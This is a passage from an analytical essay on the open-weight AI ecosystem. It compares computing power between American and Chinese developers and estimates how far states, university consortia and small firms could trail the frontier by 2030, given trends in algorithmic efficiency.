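Lambert thinks Chinese developers first published their weights to win users, attention and feedback, especially in California. Those reasons become weaker once a company has plenty of paying customers, and demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions. But political support favors continued openness. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, and Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, announced that it would publish one with 2.4 trillion parameters.

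Companies have reversed decisions about whether to publish weights before. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open weights, released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Governments could also cut off access to open models. Lambert cites an Axios report that American officials had considered measures against Chinese developers and their open models, including a trade blacklist and a rule making US companies liable for security breaches if they host the models.

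If Chinese companies kept improving their models but stopped publishing the weights, the builders who adapt those models would fall behind. They could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but their lag would grow by a month every month until someone else published a better model. The Chinese companies' own lag behind the American leaders wouldn't change.

American open models might not fill the gap quickly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's closed o3-mini had passed gpt-oss-120b's score by the end of January 2025, so a builder who relied on gpt-oss-120b in May 2026 was about 16 months behind the frontier. Google's newer Gemma 4 may be better, but Epoch AI's list doesn't include a score for it.

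## The computing gap and who can build what by 2030

Computing power matters a great deal to a builder that can no longer download a better model and has to train one. The leading American companies have over ten times as much of it as Chinese rivals such as MiniMax, and OpenAI has over a hundred times as much as Alps, the supercomputer that trained Apertus. Better training methods will let every builder do more with the same chips by 2030, but the leaders will also have many more chips.

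### Who has the chips

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
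| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI had about 160 times as much as Alps, and its total had quadrupled in each of the two previous years.

Companies in China together owned a little over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than Anthropic alone was using. The figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI describes trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chip smuggling through Malaysia in its *Data Insights*, but it doubts that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap.

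Chinese factories can't close the computing gap soon either. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as Chinese factories supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

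American export policy could change the computing gap faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Beijing may not want that many. It has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

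### How much goes into one model

A company's total computing power overstates what it puts into any one model. OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and development. Most of the research half went into small-scale experiments, synthetic text and models that the company never released.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts before selling shares. The last column is the product of the two before it.

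| Company and period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs | Spending on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu AI, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on R&D computing but only 15 times as much on final runs. A follower can see which of the leaders' ideas worked, so it should need fewer experiments, and MiniMax's figures fit that. Zhipu's don't, and without MiniMax's video model, Hailuo, its share drops to about 12% as well. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion. (These are shares of money. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher.)

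For a smaller builder, the experiments make a mid-tier model much more expensive than the final run alone. If the largest mid-tier run costs $10 million, the whole project would need $44 million of computing at MiniMax's ratio and over $100 million at OpenAI's. Apertus probably suffered from too few such experiments.

The same figures also make a very large run look more feasible for a follower. If half of OpenAI's computing power goes to research and a tenth of that goes to final training runs, those runs get about 5% of the total. With 1.7 million H100-equivalents, that is 85,000 chips for a year. At the speed of the Swiss chips, they would deliver roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 took. A company with few users and another developer's training recipe could attempt such a run with a twentieth of OpenAI's computing power.

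### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues base their argument, that leaders can stay ahead while older capabilities spread, on a simple formula. A model's performance p depends on the money i that a developer spends on training computation:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts money into FLOP at current chip prices, and f_a converts FLOP into performance with current training methods. Both improve over time, so a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any fixed sum also buys higher performance over time. This is called the performance effect, and it benefits the largest spender too.

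Suppose performance rises by one point with each tenfold increase in effective computing, which is FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A leader with 80 times a follower's FLOP is then 1.9 points ahead. If new methods make everyone ten times as efficient, both gain one point, so the follower gets closer to the leader's old level but remains 1.9 points behind. If the leader also increases its spending faster than the follower, as the largest companies have done, its lead grows.

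The result is different where performance has a ceiling. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in computing power or efficiency halves the error rate on some task. If the follower gets 40% of the answers wrong, a leader with 80 times the computing power gets about 11% wrong. After both become a thousand times more efficient, the follower gets 5% wrong and the leader 1.3%. The lead shrinks from 29 percentage points to less than 4, although the leader still has 80 times the computing power.

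Such a small lead may not matter for sorting invoices, but Pilz and colleagues expect that it could still matter a lot in lawsuits or share trading, where the point is to beat an opponent. The leader is also the first to reach any new capability that requires some minimum performance, and it has little or no competition until the access effect brings others over that threshold. How long that takes depends on how fast efficiency improves.

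### How fast efficiency improves

If the computing needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e each year, a builder with a constant number of FLOP closes a G-fold gap in

t = ln G / ln e

years. The gap between the Apertus run and one the size of Grok 4 is about 80-fold. Estimates of e vary enormously:

- In 2024 Ho and colleagues put the gain at about 3× a year, using models from 2012 to 2023 and counting only improvements in pretraining.
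- A later paper by Ho and other researchers, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), used benchmark scores to compare models within Meta's Llama families. Its central estimates run from 4× to 8×.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16× to 60× for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training.

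| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to close an 80-fold gap |
| --- | --- |
| 3× | 4.0 years |
| 6× (middle of the Llama estimates) | 2.4 years |
| 16× | 1.6 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years |

If training efficiency improves 3× a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run with as many FLOP as Apertus would match Grok 4 in mid-2029. At 6× a year, it would do so at the end of 2027, and at 16×, in early 2027.

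The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, which has greatly improved models' maths and programming in recent years. MIRI's post draws its line through only the most efficient models of each period, so an average builder is always behind that line. The Llama estimates exclude distilled models because the teacher model's computing would distort the comparison. Their intervals are also wide, with one running from 1× (no improvement) to 10×.

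Replies to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong argue that its estimated rate is too high because developers train later models harder towards benchmarks and benchmark questions leak into training data. Later models also reason for longer before they answer, which moves some of the cost from training to use. The post's author accepted some of these limits but regards training for reasoning as real progress, like the transformer.

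Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls several times a year, possibly ten times or more, and suggests that cleaner and more useful training data might explain most of the decline. It gives no precise share, and it warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If data is the main cause, a developer behind the leaders gets the improvement only when it gets the data. Such a developer could download FineWeb, a public web dataset, on the day of its release, but it doesn't have access to the tasks that Anthropic pays experts to write.

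Improvements may also help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or 2.7× a year, but suggests that at 10^16 FLOP the gain could be only 20-fold, or 1.35× a year. Much of the difference comes from the switch from the LSTM, an earlier design, to the transformer. A mid-tier builder, working with 10^24 FLOP or more, should get most of this benefit. Students testing ideas on four chips get less of it, and their results may mislead them about what works at full size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly finds that the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and confirm.

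*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) is less encouraging for followers. It finds that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold in total, while the computing used to train frontier models grew nearly 5,000-fold. If efficiency rose 3× a year, a 7.5-fold gain would take less than two years. Developers also differed by up to 61-fold in the computing they needed to reach the same capability, which suggests that some of the progress stays inside companies. Someone planning to build a broadly capable model from scratch should probably count on efficiency gains of 3× to 6× a year. The 16× rate is more plausible for a builder who needs only a few well-tested skills and can train a model on a stronger model's outputs to get them.

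### Training budgets in 2030

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast that the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times as much computing as the largest models at the time of the forecast, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. That means growth of 4× a year, reaching about 5×10^29 FLOP if Grok 4 is the starting point. Epoch AI projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 would draw 9 gigawatts if trends continue. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so 9 gigawatts would cost about $340 billion.

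The growth may slow before then. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so they can still grow by taking a larger share. If their share starts at 20% and rises by a third each year, it will reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry. To keep up growth of 4× a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending each year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

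Making training runs longer won't help much more either. Training time for frontier models has grown 1.4× a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If the compute used in the largest runs grew 2.5× a year, as the computing power of chips sold has recently, it would reach 5×10^28 FLOP in 2030, a tenth of the trend forecast.

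For now, the leading AI companies can raise the money they need for computing. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows how much one company has committed, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Chips are scarcer than money. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest American data-centre companies can't meet demand, even with capital spending of nearly $700 billion this year. Smaller builders are already paying more because the leaders want so many chips, with hourly rental prices up about 30% in the first months of 2026.

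Forecasts suggest that large training runs will still become fairly common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million. If chips keep becoming 30% more cost-effective each year, the same run would cost about $27 million in 2030, which many companies could pay.

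These forecasts are hard to check. Epoch AI estimates that xAI alone had trained two models above 10^26 FLOP by September 2025, Grok-3 and Grok 4, but nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. Many developers no longer disclose their training computation. Epoch AI therefore looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest ones known to have passed 10^25 FLOP, then tries to estimate their training computation. As efficiency improves, a good score becomes weaker evidence of a large training run. Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

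### Limits for each kind of builder

The table below estimates what different builders could train from scratch in mid-2030, without distillation or downloaded parameters. It assumes that the leaders' largest runs grow 4× a year from Grok 4 and that everyone gets improvements in efficiency at the same time. The lag is then

lag = ln G / ln(4 × e)

where G is the leader's FLOP divided by the builder's in 2030. The funded follower has a tenth of the leader's computing. The state lets one project use a machine like Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, for four months. The consortium spends as much on its final run as the Apertus team did, and the small firm spends $1 million on all its R&D computing, with the same share for the final run as MiniMax. For both, a dollar buys 30% more computing each year.

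| Builder | FLOP for the final run | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Lag at 3× a year | Lag at 6× a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading company | 5×10^29 | 1,300 trillion | none | none |
| Funded follower | 5×10^28 | 410 trillion | 11 months | 9 months |
| State | 5×10^26 | 41 trillion | 2.8 years | 2.2 years |
| University consortium | 2×10^25 | 9 trillion | 4.0 years | 3.1 years |
| Small firm | 8×10^23 | 1.7 trillion | 5.4 years | 4.2 years |

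If the leaders' runs grow only 2.5× a year, the lags hardly change. With efficiency improving 3× a year, the state would be 2.3 years behind and the consortium 3.8. The leaders would have a smaller advantage in FLOP, but each month of lag would also represent less progress.

The follower's lag of 9 to 11 months is longer than most measured lags. Distillation could explain the difference. If it cut the tenfold gap to about threefold, in line with Epoch AI's guess, the lag at 3× a year would fall to six months. Other combinations of rates and gaps would fit the measured lags just as well, so the match doesn't confirm these estimates.

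**Leading companies** run short of chips before text, since they already want more chips than they can get. A training run of 5×10^29 FLOP would need over three times the effective stock of text, and even the 5×10^28 FLOP run expected under slower growth would need about all of it. Putting half the budget into post-training would cut the need for text by about 30% and make good training environments matter more. Money could become the limit late in the decade if AI revenues disappoint investors.

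**Funded followers** are also short of chips, and the Chinese ones are short even when they have money. The Information reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has secured a $30 billion loan, but it cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips in China. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, mainly to run models. They would equal about 80,000 H100s. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* says the site may not start even partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028. If DeepSeek used the whole cluster for training and got as much out of each H100-equivalent as the Swiss team did, a run the size of Grok 4's would take a year. It would probably get less, because Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about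 to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

A Chinese follower may therefore fall below a tenth of the leaders' computing power. If the gap were 25-fold, the current ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, its lag at 3× a year would be about 16 months instead of 11. Smaller followers also lack money, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. If the need for text keeps doubling each year, text becomes a problem for a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power about 20 months later than for the leaders.

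**States** can pay for large enough machines, such as Solstice or the European Union's planned gigafactories, but rarely reserve one for a single project. There is enough English text for a training run of 41 trillion tokens if the project repeats its best material and includes code. A state that accepts only openly licensed text, or wants to train mostly in a smaller national language, would run out of text long before chips became the limit.

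**University consortia** most need computing time for experiments. On the table's assumptions, their 2030 model would be better than Grok 4 but only about as good as the leaders' models of 2026 or 2027. Nine trillion tokens of English are free to download, and training on even 200 tokens per parameter would take only about 28 trillion. Many practice tasks are also free. If a consortium got four times the computing its final run needs, it might improve its model more by using the extra to test settings than by making the run longer. For languages like Norwegian or Tamil, text remains a tighter limit than computing, however many chips a consortium has.

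**Small firms** lack the money to train a general model worth using. With $1 million, a firm could train a model in 2030 that roughly matched the frontier of 2025 or early 2026, but it can already download better ones. Adapting a downloaded model costs far less, so the firm's main constraint becomes specialised data. A firm can start at once if it already holds useful records and has the right to train on them, but if it needs a competitor's archive, the owner may refuse to sell, as happened to ROSS.
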